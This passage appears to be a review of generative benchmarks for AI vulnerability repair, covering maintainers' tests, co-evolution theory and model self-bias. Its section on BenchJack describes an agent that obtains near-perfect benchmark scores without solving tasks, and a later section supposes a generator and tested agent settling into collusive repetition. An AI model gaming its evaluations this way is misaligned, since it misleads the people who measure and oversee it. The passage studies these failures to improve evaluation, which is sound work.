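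The comparison also depends on a correct reference patch. If the generator's patch made the photo viewer drop every caption longer than 32 bytes, an agent whose patch kept the valid ones would fail. The Maryland researchers therefore reviewed every reference patch by hand. They discarded tasks in which the developers' security fix had not removed the cause of the vulnerability, and removed unrelated changes from other fixes. Without such a review, stricter checks would also fail agents more often for not repeating the generator's mistakes.

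### Tests written by the maintainers

When maintainers fix a vulnerability, they often add tests that come from neither the generator nor the tested agent. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that such tests can also reflect where the vulnerability's cause lies and how best to repair it.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used maintainers' tests to grade patches for 112 past bugs in 84 projects. A patched program had to compile, run the proof of concept ten times without crashing, and pass the project's existing tests. It then had to pass the tests that the maintainers had added with the official fix. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three Claude models in the study, stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the added tests in only 60.7%. About a third of the patches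 that stopped the crash failed the added tests. The existing tests caught few of these failures, since 94.6% of all patches passed them. CyberGym-E2E and CyberForge rely on existing tests to show that a program still works.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed PHP because the second limit is a list instead of a number or text. The official fix still allows `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP treats the text "0" as a number. A more defensive patch gives an error whenever either limit isn't text, so this valid call no longer works. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but only the maintainers' new test distinguishes them.

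In tests by Le and colleagues, the share of crashes stopped rose from 77.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 90.2% with Opus 4.7, while the share of patches passing the maintainers' tests rose from 43.8% to 60.7%. Le and colleagues conclude that newer models are getting better at suppressing crashes but only slightly better at writing patches that satisfy the maintainers. Their figures support the milder conclusion that the gap between the two measures is still large but narrowed from 33.9 to 29.5 percentage points. Each model had only one full run, so small differences may be due to chance.

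Manual review also suggests that many patches that stop a crash are wrong. The repair system in *CodeMechanic* (2026) produced 51 patches that passed a replay of the proof of concept. Reviewers found that 17 broke intended functions, 17 were acceptable but fell short of the developers' repair, and 17 were functionally equivalent to it.

Maintainers' tests can also reject a sound patch, for example by requiring one of several reasonable designs. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. In one case, an agent correctly fixed a flaw and added its own test to a file that the maintainers had also changed. The grader couldn't insert the maintainers' version and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one full run, and the researchers now restore the test files before grading.

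PatchEval, whose expert-written tests served as the comparison for CVE-Factory, had a similar fault. According to the project page for *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), PatchEval's makers revised the tests in July 2026 because some depended too closely on one particular patch. Some disagreements between the agents' tests and the experts' may therefore come from mistakes by the experts.

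When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built CWE-bench, they looked for both bad patches that passed and good patches that failed. Panels of AI judges inspected patched programs, and people then read cases in which the panel disagreed with the execution check, which alone determines the score. Based on these reviews, the researchers added tests for incomplete repairs, replaced tests that expected one particular code structure, and corrected the judges' instructions where the judges had been wrong.

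A generative benchmark could not use maintainers' tests immediately, because when a generator finds a new flaw, the maintainers have not yet fixed it or written tests for the fix. Some never write any. In *cve bench*, the developer giovannigatti planned to use maintainers' tests for a small benchmark but found that many fixes came without them. The benchmark's operators could store the agents' patches and grade them again if tests appear later. This would also check the generator's answer key against evidence it did not produce.

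### Repairing the grader automatically

Agents can search for grading errors as well as introduce them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. Tested on ten popular benchmarks for coding, web browsing and other computer work, BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks.

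The researchers then added a second agent to fix the grading faults BenchJack finds, after which BenchJack audits the benchmark again. After three rounds on four benchmarks whose initial design was good, BenchJack could obtain an illegitimate pass on fewer than 10% of tasks in each, and on none in the computer-use benchmarks WebArena and OSWorld. On several of the other benchmarks, the repairs stopped the first illegitimate solution, but BenchJack soon found another. Wang and colleagues attribute this to faults in the basic design, such as too little separation between the agent being tested and the grader.

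This loop resembles the proposal because one agent's success gives the other something to improve. However, it keeps the same tasks and repairs only their grading, so it doesn't find vulnerabilities, widen the range of flaws or make the tasks harder. The auditor also has a simpler goal than a generator, because a high score with no work done is clear evidence of a fault. A generator must show that a new flaw is real and that its answer key is right.

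A rate of zero means BenchJack found no further illegitimate solution, but another auditor might find one. Both agents ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same faults. The repaired grader must also still accept honest solutions, and a low rate of illegitimate ones does not show that it does.

Human checks remain useful. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a coding benchmark, uses a repeatable process to decide whether to repair or discard each task that an audit flags. If the researchers change a task's instructions, someone who has not seen the solution tries to solve the task from the new text. The paper also cites an argument that some faults appear only once agents are strong enough to reach them. A growing benchmark would therefore need repeated audits of its old tasks as well as its new ones.

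### Real targets without an answer key

*FrontierCyber*, published by the AI security lab Irregular in June 2026, grades agents without reference patches. Agents attack real phones, databases, networks and other systems, with no planted bugs and no hints about where to look. Each challenge specifies the starting position, the tools and the goal. For instance, an agent might have to read a secret file on a server that uses our photo viewer to make thumbnails. It succeeds if it reports a hidden value from the file, whichever flaw it used.

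This works because a successful attack is itself proof that the vulnerability can be exploited. A repair is harder to verify because it has to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, so *FrontierCyber* could not replace the patching tasks. Most of its challenges test whether the agent can find vulnerabilities in current software, but some use older versions with known vulnerabilities and test only whether the agent can exploit them.

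When a challenge has no planted flaw, nobody knows beforehand how hard it is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly others have already examined the code, the strength of the defences and the likely number of steps. It then places the challenge in one of four difficulty bands and adjusts the estimate after seeing how the agents do. If every agent fails, the target may be very hard or may have no usable flaw, so the company judges the agents' ability across the whole set of challenges.

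Agents also receive credit for partial progress. On one phone, for example, Irregular installed an app whose unique name a browser should not be able to see. If an agent attacking through the browser mentions the name, it has probably got past one of the browser's protections. Experts review cases that automatic checks cannot settle.

Irregular reports that models completed some challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, but it left detailed results to a later report.

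### Comparing scores over time

Each *FrontierCyber* evaluation uses a dated snapshot, which records the challenges, software versions, goals and scoring rules. Irregular warns that a result from June and one from September are not comparable even on the same snapshot. If someone published one of the flaws in July, the challenge would be easier by September.

A generative benchmark also replaces the tasks. Suppose one agent solves 60% of the tasks in June, and a newer agent solves 60% of a new set in September. In the statistical model that *SecProbe* uses, if the parameter a is set to 1 and the tasks within each set are equally difficult, the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. That difference is about 0.4 in both months. The scores would be identical whether ability and difficulty had both stayed the same or both risen by one unit.

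Common tasks can separate these explanations. Suppose both agents also attempt 100 unchanged tasks, of which the June agent solves 50 and the September agent 73. The increase in ability is then

ln(0.73 / 0.27) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 1

so the new tasks must be about one unit harder as well. Without the common tasks, the September score would suggest that agents had made no progress. Running the June agent again on the September tasks would provide a similar link, as long as its model is still available.

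Testing conditions also have to stay the same for scores to be comparable over time. Le and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project raised the share of crashes it stopped in C and C++ programs from 72% to 92%. If a benchmark added such instructions between two rounds of testing, the agents would appear to have improved greatly even if they had not changed.

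The stable part of the mixed benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues favour could supply the common tasks, but these tasks would have to stay secret and keep the same difficulty. The 150 private tasks in CWE-bench are a possible model. The best agents solve 67% of them on average per attempt, which leaves room for improvement. The operators would have to introduce new common tasks before agents solve nearly all the old ones, because the scores would then no longer show further progress. They would also have to run both sets together for a while to put the old and new scores on the same scale.

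## What mathematical models say about the loop

An execution check can confirm that an agent solved a task, but not that the flaws in the tasks resemble those in real software. Whether they do depends on which flaws the generator finds. A short calculation illustrates how far the generator's bias toward certain flaws can distort a score. The numbers are invented, and the calculation does not come from the literature.

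### Circularity as a formula

Let g be the chance that the generator finds a flaw of a given class, and s the chance that the tested agent solves a task built on such a flaw. Assume finding and solving are independent within a class, so the flaws the generator finds are no easier for the agent than the ones the generator misses. E[·] is the average over classes, weighted by how common each is in real software.

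If every real flaw became a task, the agent would score E[s], its true score. But only the flaws that the generator finds become tasks, so classes with a high g count for more, and the benchmark score is E[gs] / E[g]. The difference between the two is

E[gs] / E[g] − E[s] = (E[gs] − E[g]E[s]) / E[g] = Cov(g, s) / E[g]

The covariance, Cov(g, s), is positive when the generator and the tested agent tend to be good at the same classes. A generator that strongly favors some classes does no harm if the agent is equally good at all of them, because the covariance is then zero.

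For example, a set of 200 real flaws might be half buffer overflows and half missing authorization checks. The generator finds 80% of the overflows and 20% of the authorization flaws, which makes 100 tasks. The tested agent solves 70% of overflows and 10% of authorization flaws, so its true score is 0.40. On the benchmark, it solves 56 of the 80 overflow tasks and 2 of the 20 authorization tasks, so it scores 0.58. The formula gives the same excess of 0.18, which is the covariance of 0.09 divided by the average g of 0.5.

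The distortion can also reverse a ranking. Another agent that solves 35% of overflows and 55% of authorization flaws has a true score of 0.45. It is the better of the two, but it ranks second on the same 100 tasks, with a score of 0.39.

Adding a second generator may help very little. If it finds 70% of the overflows and 30% of the authorization flaws, and the operators pool all the tasks, the first agent scores 0.55. Most of the duplicates are overflows, so removing them would lower the score to about 0.51, provided the two generators search independently. If the second generator instead finds 20% of the overflows and 80% of the authorization flaws, it balances the first one exactly, and the score falls to the correct 0.40.

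Balancing two generators does not correct for a weakness they share. If there are also 100 flaws of a third class, such as errors in a shop's discount rules, that neither generator finds and the agent never solves, the true score drops to 0.27, but the score measured with the balanced pair stays at 0.40. Comparing the two generators would not reveal the problem, because neither has produced a task of that class.

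Operators who know how common each class is could score each class separately and average the scores, weighted by how common the classes are. In the two-class example, this gives 0.40 even with the first generator alone. However, this method cannot score a class without tasks, and estimates of how common a class is come from flaws that somebody found. The benchmark also inflates the score if, within a class, both the generator and the agent do better on obvious overflows than on subtle ones. The formula then applies with obvious and subtle overflows as separate classes.

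The simplest assumption about an agent taking its own test is that it finds and solves flaws equally well, so g = s. The excess is then Var(s) / E[s], which is never negative. The first agent would score 0.625 on its own test, compared with a true score of 0.40. Real models may find and solve flaws at different rates, so their self-bias has to be measured experimentally.

Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the bias to grow from round to round. The same case shows that it could, if training strengthens what the agent already does well. Suppose training on its own tasks, which are mostly overflows, raises the agent's success rate on overflows from 70% to 90% and leaves the rest unchanged. Its true score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, while its score on a new test of its own rises from 0.625 to 0.82. If training had instead raised its success rate on authorization flaws from 10% to 30%, its true score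 would also be 0.50, but it would score only 0.58 on its own new test.

Keeping only hard tasks can produce the opposite error. With the same two classes and a generator that finds half of each, the benchmark starts with 50 overflow tasks and 50 authorization tasks. The first agent attempts them all, and the operators keep the 15 overflow tasks and 45 authorization tasks it fails. On a fresh attempt, it should solve 15 of these 60, or 25%, although its true score is 0.40. An agent with the opposite strengths has the same true score but would solve 55% of them. Discarding the tasks that one agent solves therefore penalises that agent and others like it.

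### When each round collects the last model's mistakes

For some benchmarks for language and image models, people look for examples that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model with those examples, and the process repeats. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines whether this process keeps producing better models.

They study classifiers, which sort examples into two groups. A security version would be a detector that labels each function in a program as vulnerable or safe. Each round has three steps:

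1. Developers train a detector on the current dataset.
2. Annotators find the functions that it labels wrongly.
3. The next dataset combines the original data with the errors from every round so far, each in equal proportion.

At the end, all the detectors vote on each function, and the majority decides.

The model generously assumes that a perfect detector exists, that the annotators can find all of a detector's errors, and that data are unlimited. It also assumes that training always works, except that a detector may get a small share ε of the current dataset wrong. If ε were zero, no two detectors would be wrong about the same function, so three rounds would be enough for a perfect vote.

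With ε at 1% and a million functions, the first detector may mislabel up to 10,000. Those errors make up half of the second dataset, so the second detector can repeat at most 2% of them, or 200, without exceeding 1% overall. It may make up to 20,000 errors on the original million. By the same reasoning, the third detector can repeat at most 3% of each earlier set of errors, which is 300 of the first detector's and 600 of the second's. The vote is wrong only where at least two detectors are wrong, so it makes at most 200 + 300 + 600 = 1,100 errors, or 0.11%. In general, the limit is 11ε², which is much lower than ε when ε is small.

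This calculation assumes that the original data have the same mix of functions as the real software. If they don't, the limit rises by 8ε times a distance between the two, which measures how much the rate of disagreement between any two detectors can change from the original data to the real software. A distance of 0.1 would add 0.8 percentage points and cancel most of the improvement. A loop that starts from a biased set of tasks therefore has a much weaker guarantee, even with perfect annotators.

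### Why more rounds may not help

The detectors can keep sharing a few mistakes. For example, each one might mislabel 5,000 of the million functions, with 25 the same every time and the other 4,975 not mislabeled by any earlier detector. The shared 25 make up only 0.5% of each earlier set of errors, so a new detector can get all 25 wrong again and stay within its 1% limit. Since every detector gets them wrong, so does the vote. With these numbers, the pattern can continue for 200 rounds, until nearly every function has been mislabeled by at least one detector.

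By then, each early set of errors makes up only about half a percent of the dataset. A new detector could get one of those sets entirely wrong and still meet the target. Shirali and colleagues describe this failure on earlier errors as a form of catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to lose old skills when it learns new ones.

They prove that an unlucky sequence can keep the error at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight the data and the votes. This is the sense in which progress can stall after three rounds. With ε at 1%, the error after three rounds is at most 0.11%, which is 88 times the lower bound of 0.00125%, so later rounds may still bring a real improvement. The theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee an error of a smaller order than ε², and sequences other than the worst case may do much better.

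Wrong labels make matters worse. If the share of examples with random labels exceeds ε, no detector can do well on those examples, and they come to fill a substantial part of the dataset. Wrong answer keys would have a similar effect on a generative benchmark. Suppose 40 of 1,000 tasks have keys that reject every correct solution, and an agent solves 90% of the other 960. The agent fails 136 tasks, and 29% of these have a wrong key, compared with 4% of the original set. If a better agent solves 99% of the 960, about 80% of the tasks it fails have a wrong key. A benchmark that keeps the tasks agents fail therefore needs better grading as agents improve.

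### A design with more layers

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a hierarchical design, which treats a three-round process as one step of a larger process. The first three detectors vote, and the annotators collect the errors of that vote. These errors go into the starting data for the next three detectors, and a third group follows. Finally, the three groups vote. The error is then at most of order ε³, which for an ε of 1% is a hundred times smaller than ε², apart from constant factors. They also prove that an unlucky sequence can keep the error at ε³/2 or more, so the design does not guarantee ε⁴, the error that would result if the second layer squared the error of the first.

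This design takes nine rounds of annotation instead of three, and a third layer would take 27. No dynamic benchmark with human annotators had run for more than 20 rounds when the paper was written. The rounds must also run in sequence, because annotators working on separate copies of the process may find the same errors.

In a third method, each round's errors change the model directly and make it more complex. In theory this can remove all errors, but one of its two versions may take extremely long when there are many possible inputs, and the other requires a calculation over every possible input.

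### The simulations

A worst case in a proof may never occur in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple design. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, and kept only the images it classified correctly. A network of the same kind could therefore classify all the remaining images correctly. In each of 100 runs, they trained a series of new networks, each time giving more weight to images that earlier networks had misclassified.

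The vote's error never settled at zero. Whether a run was doing well or poorly, it stayed that way. In fifty runs on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether the first implies the second, the error also levelled off above zero, but it fluctuated more.

On CIFAR-10, the error after four rounds barely predicted the error after 25 (correlation 0.18, not statistically significant). A run's resemblance to the unlucky sequence was a better predictor. To measure this resemblance, the researchers took the mistakes that pairs of networks had in common and calculated the fraction that the vote also made. That fraction correlated with the final error at 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and, measured after six rounds, at 0.68 on SNLI. The operators of a generative benchmark could similarly record whether successive agents fail the same tasks, since an early average score may poorly predict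 later progress.

The networks had roughly 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model. The simulations make the unlucky sequence a more plausible explanation, but they don't show how soon a loop with large agents would stall.

### Agents instead of annotators

The theory applies only if developers train models on the tasks, because it is about whether that training improves the models. If developers use the tasks only as a test, the stall does not arise, but the covariance still does.

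The outlook is worse than in the theory when a generator replaces the annotators. The theory's most favourable assumption is that annotators find all of a detector's errors, but a generator finds only some. If it never finds discount errors, they will not enter the dataset, and agents will not learn to handle them, however many rounds are run. The generator may also write wrong answer keys, while the main result assumes that the keys are correct.

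The theory also assumes that real software keeps the same mix of flaws. But new kinds of software appear, such as AI tools with flaws that older benchmarks didn't include. Each change makes the original data less representative of real software.

The assumption that ε stays the same in every round probably fails in the other direction. Larger training runs and better methods also improve models, so the share of a dataset that a new model gets wrong may fall for reasons unrelated to the loop. Agents could then improve well beyond the third round, and the operators might credit the tasks with progress that would have happened without them. To measure the tasks' effect, the operators would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without them.

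Voting carries over poorly from detectors to agents that write patches, because a detector chooses between two labels, while two correct patches can differ. For a proof of concept, an execution check is better than a vote because it can identify the one attempt that works, so only one agent has to succeed. Even this check would not help in the unlucky sequence, where every detector makes the same 25 mistakes for 200 rounds.

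Agents can write tasks fast enough that nine or 27 rounds look feasible. In CVE-Factory, they need less than an hour per task. But each round still needs a newly trained agent, and the rounds have to run one after another.

The largest difference is that the annotators in the theory don't learn, whereas the generator in the proposed loop improves too. Older research covers what happens when both sides change.

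### Going in circles

In co-evolutionary computation, researchers maintain two groups of programs, often candidates and tests, and judge each program by how it does against the other group. They keep the better ones, alter them slightly and repeat. The method is attractive for problems with no obvious measure of success because nobody has to define what a good candidate is.

One way the loop can fail is that wins need not add up to progress. Watson and Pollack (2001) note in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* that if A beats B and B beats C, C may still beat A. They study this in simple "number games", where players are points on a grid.

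In a small example of the same kind, each player is a pair of numbers. When two players meet, they compare the number on which they differ least, and the player with the higher one wins. The player (1, 6) beats (4, 5) because they differ least on the second number. Similarly, (2, 4) beats (1, 6) on the first number, and (4, 5) beats (2, 4) on the second. If the winner always replaces the loser, the game can start with (4, 5), move to (1, 6), then to (2, 4), and return to (4, 5). Every newcomer beats the player before it, but if a player's quality is the sum of its two numbers, quality goes from 9 to 7 to 6 and back to 9.

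A security loop could cycle in a similar way if agents forget earlier skills. Suppose an agent has just trained on overflows and now solves 90% of them but only 20% of authorization flaws. The generator switches to authorization flaws because this agent finds them harder. After more training, the agent solves 90% of those, but its success on overflows has fallen to 20%, so the generator switches back. In every round the agent's score on the current class rises from 20% to 90%, but its average over the two classes is still 55% at the end.

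Cycles of this kind seem to be common. Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that earlier competitive experiments had not shown long-term progress against new opponents. The most common outcome was that the programs kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, and a language model that trains on a mixture of old and new tasks may forget less.

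### Losing contact and settling for too little

Co-evolution also stops if one side gets too far ahead, which researchers call disengagement. Every contest then ends the same way, so the results no longer show which candidates or tests are better. In the statistical model that *SecProbe* uses, with a = 1, an agent has about one chance in 22,000 of solving a task that is ten units too difficult for it. An agent one unit better has about one chance in 8,000. If both attempt 100 such tasks, both will almost certainly score zero, and nobody can tell from the scores which one to keep.

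A generator that plants flaws could lose contact in this way by hiding them too well. One that searches for existing flaws is more likely to fall behind the tested agents. Operators can avoid the first problem by admitting only tasks that at least one agent has solved. But the test then contains no task that all current agents fail, and if agents suddenly improve, they could solve every task in it.

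A third danger is that the two sides settle into a state that suits both. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), citing Ficici and Pollack (1998), warns of a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating. Sklar, Blair and Pollack describe a related problem in a project where software tutors and human students learn from each other. They model learning as a game between teacher and student, and note that learning can fail because the two in effect collude.

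A generator and the agent it tests could settle into a state where neither can do better by changing alone. Suppose the generator gets a point for each task that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others, the agent gets a point for each success, and both specialise in overflows. The generator would lose points by switching to authorization flaws, because the agent would fail every attempt. The agent would gain nothing by learning about authorization, because no task requires it. The generator therefore keeps planting the same mistake in new programs. Rewarding tasks of medium difficulty prevents loss of contact, but it does not prevent this repetition.

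### Why a steady score reveals so little

In all of these cases, the operators could see a stable success rate, like the 60% in both June and September. A loop that always chooses tasks the current agents have an even chance of solving produces a stable rate by design.

An evaluator can distinguish most of these cases by using shared tasks and rerunning older agents. The table uses the same statistical model to show an agent and a generator over three rounds. In the first and last rows, ability and difficulty change by one unit per round. The row on forgetting uses invented figures for an agent that learns a new class in every round and forgets the old one.

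| What happens over three rounds | New agent, new tasks | New agent, first tasks | First agent, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides improve | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Neither side changes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The agent learns one class and forgets another | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Both sides get worse | 50% | 12% | 88% |

Only the first column comes from the loop's ordinary operation, and it is the same in every row. A cycle that has returned to its starting point by the third round would look just like the second row. The operators would notice the cycle only if they included tasks from the round in between.

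*A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, by Bader-Natal and Pollack, builds on a table introduced by Cliff and Miller that compares each generation on one side with each generation on the other. Cliff and Miller and their successors entered only the best member of each generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack argue that this is not enough to detect the common failures, partly because "best" has several reasonable definitions. They instead average over all members, then compare the newest generation with the oldest one in memory. In number games and rock-paper-scissors, this method distinguished an arms race from disengagement and cycling.

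Testing every agent on every task over twelve monthly rounds, with 10 agents and 600 tasks per round, would take 12 × 12 × 10 × 600 = 864,000 attempts. Testing only the newest and oldest agents on all the tasks would take 144,000. That could still cost $1.44 million at CyberGym-E2E's limit of $10 per attempt, so operators would probably use a sample of the tasks.

### What an outside yardstick adds

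Old tasks cannot fully replace independent ones. Simione and Nolfi distinguish local progress against current opponents, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against new ones. An agent can make historical progress by training on the benchmark's old tasks, and it may even remember the answers. Such progress is weak evidence of how it would do on a flaw that the loop has never produced.

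The covariance example shows why. The balanced pair of generators never found the third class, so their old tasks don't contain it either. If training raises the agent's success on overflows from 70% to 90%, its score on both old and new tasks rises from 0.40 to 0.50, while its true score rises from 0.27 to 0.33. The agent does improve, but the loop's scores overstate both the improvement and the agent's final level.

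A fixed set of outside tasks that the loop cannot influence can reveal the difference if it covers the missing class. This set has its own g, since the people who write it also find some classes of flaw more easily than others. Tasks from bug reports, expert audits and fuzzers would all have gaps, but probably not the same gaps as tasks written by a language model. If the outside set and the loop give different results, at least one of them is biased, and the operators can compare the results class by class.

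*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces many failures of co-evolution to the lack of a reference that is stable but keeps improving. An external benchmark, like any shared set of tasks, therefore needs replacement tasks from time to time. If operators take these from the loop's own generators, the benchmark inherits the generators' blind spots. The replacements must come from outside the loop, and developers must not train on them or use them to choose the next generator.

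## Experiments in which models take tests they wrote

According to the covariance formula, an agent gains from its own test when it finds and solves the same classes of flaw. No published experiment appears to have measured this gain with agents that search real software for vulnerabilities. Two controlled studies from 2025 measured it elsewhere, one with mathematics and language questions and the other with translation. In both, several models each wrote a test, and every model then took all the tests, which separates a model's advantage on its own test from its general ability.

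### A gain of about 10% in mathematics

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models imitate two human-written benchmarks, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B. Each model wrote both the questions and the answer key.

Some of these tests were easier than others, so the researchers compared each model with a group of reference models. Let a be the model's accuracy on a test and r the reference models' average accuracy on the same test. Then

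self-bias = (a / r on the model's own test) − (a / r on the human-written test)

For example, a model might score 60% on the human-written test, where the reference models also average 60%, so its ratio is 1. On an easier test that it wrote itself, it might score 77.2% while the reference models average 70%, which gives a ratio of 1.103 and a self-bias of 0.103. The seven models' average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

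Some models did worse, relative to the others, on nearly all the model-written tests than on the human-written one. The researchers suspected that these models had seen the human-written questions in training, and a statistical test for such contamination flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. The self-bias measured for any single model is therefore unreliable. The average across models is more reliable because the seven models also served as the reference group. Their ratios on the human-written test average 1 whether or not some of them had seen the questions, so contamination raises some models' self-bias and lowers others' without changing the mean.

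### Wrong keys, topics and wording

A model could have an advantage on a test it wrote because it makes the same mistakes in the answer key and in its answers, because it chooses topics it is good at, or because it finds its own wording easier to understand. Yuan and colleagues estimated each effect by changing one part of a test at a time. The percentages in the table are shares of the sum of the three effects.

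| Source of self-bias | How the researchers isolated it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human-written questions, with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The model's questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style | Human-written questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
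| Whole test | The model's own questions and key | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three effects add up to 0.137 in mathematics and 0.068 in language, more than the self-bias of the whole test, so they must overlap. In mathematics, subtracting the key effect from the total leaves a self-bias of 0.011, while adding the other two effects gives 0.045. The share of self-bias that correct keys would remove is therefore uncertain and should not be read as exactly 67%.

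The domain estimate is also less certain than the table suggests. o3-mini replaced human annotators, who would have been too expensive for so many combinations, so any mistakes it made became part of the supposedly neutral answer key. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also from OpenAI and may share some of o3-mini's tendencies.

A model's own answer key helps it because the model tends to repeat its answers, whether or not they are correct. Suppose one model answers a two-option question with A 70% of the time, and another does so 30% of the time. If each model's key comes from one attempt and its answer from a second attempt, the two match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If each model's answer is marked against the other model's key, the probability is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

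Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that, averaged over a group of models, a model agrees with its own answer key at least as much as with the key of a randomly chosen member of the group. The difference is half the average squared distance between the models' answer probabilities, so it disappears if all the models answer alike, even if they are all wrong.

### Pooling tests from several models

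Yuan and colleagues combine tests from several models to reduce self-bias. They first change the individual questions, then decide how much of each test to use.

1. Each model lists features that a question can have, such as its topic, with possible values. It then sees all the models' lists, merges them into a broader one and writes its questions from that.
2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question.
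3. All the models answer the question. Its original writer compares their answers and reasoning with its own key and decides on a final answer.
4. The tests start with equal weights. Each model's score on the pool is the weighted average of its scores on the separate tests.
5. For each test, the method calculates the correlation between the models' scores on that test and their scores on the pool. These correlations become the new weights, with negative ones set to almost zero. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the weights settle.
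6. The final benchmark takes questions at random from each test in proportion to its weight.

The researchers tried this method on three subjects, each with two ways of writing questions. On average, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from pooling. With the better of the two question-writing methods, self-bias in mathematics started at 0.121, and the first three steps reduced it only to 0.100. Pooling with equal weights reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights reduced it to 0.014. Comparing answers in step 3 raised the accuracy of the answer keys, again as judged by o3-mini, only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

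Part of the fall to almost zero results from how the ratios are calculated. Once all the models take the same pooled test, their ratios average 1 across the reference group, so some models' gains largely cancel others' losses in the average. The rise in correlation is better evidence that the pooled benchmark measures ability more accurately.

The adjusted weights could also backfire in a security benchmark, because they treat agreement with the pool as a sign of low bias. In an invented example, three agents write tests of equal length. Two of the tests contain 80% overflows and 20% authorization flaws, and the third has the opposite mix. The agents solve 70%, 50% and 35% of overflows, and 10%, 40% and 55% of authorization flaws. If the two classes are equally common in real software, the agents' true scores are 40%, 45% and 45%. Equal weights give 46%, 46% and 43%. The adjusted weights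 soon exclude the test with mostly authorization flaws, because its results conflict with those of the other two. The scores then become 58%, 48% and 39%, which gives the agent with the lowest true score a clear lead. Merging the topic lists in step 1 might prevent this imbalance, but only for classes that at least one model lists.

### Models that also mark the answers

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to study translation, which has no answer key. Each model wrote 200 texts each in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6.

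The researchers converted the scores into ranks, where 1 is best. A model's bias is the average rank it gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it, so a negative bias means the model favours itself. On Bemba, for instance, Claude's bias was −0.617, which means it placed itself about 0.6 ranks higher than the others did.

Averaged over the four languages, every model ranked itself first.

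| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude came last on both of the other models' tests and first on its own, so the choice of a translation model would have depended on which model wrote the test. In the results for individual languages, the only exception was Gemini on Kurdish, with a bias of 0.005. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models have seen more Kurdish than Bemba, Aymara or Luo, and so write more varied texts in it.

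The ranking by the other two models is only a stand-in for quality. If Claude were the best translator and the others undervalued it, its bias would still be negative. But three models cannot all be the best, so at least some of the preference is unjustified.

The researchers also measured the effects of writing and judging separately. For writing, they had an independent translation metric, MetricX-QE, score the translations. For judging, they had the models score translations of texts written by people.

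| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's bias from writing the test and its bias from judging compound. All three models showed significantly more bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test. However, only Claude showed more bias from doing both than from judging alone. This comparison is rough because the judging experiment used different texts, but the figures only weakly support the claim that the two biases always compound.

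Later papers disagree about the size of the judging effect. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most judges favoured models from their own family more than human raters and unrelated judges did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a correction to earlier measurements of this preference. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction reduced the measured preference from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 29.4% to a statistically insignificant 4.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models like model-written text in general but show no detectable extra preference for their own. Security benchmarks can avoid much of this possible bias by grading with an execution check, but it could still affect results where a model acts as judge, as in HoF-Bench.

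### Prompts for variety and filtering

The proposal for generative benchmarks relies on diversity to limit circularity. In the translation study, prompting for diversity did not prevent the bias. The prompts assigned each text a topic, subtopic, style and length, and the requested texts ranged from poetry to patents.

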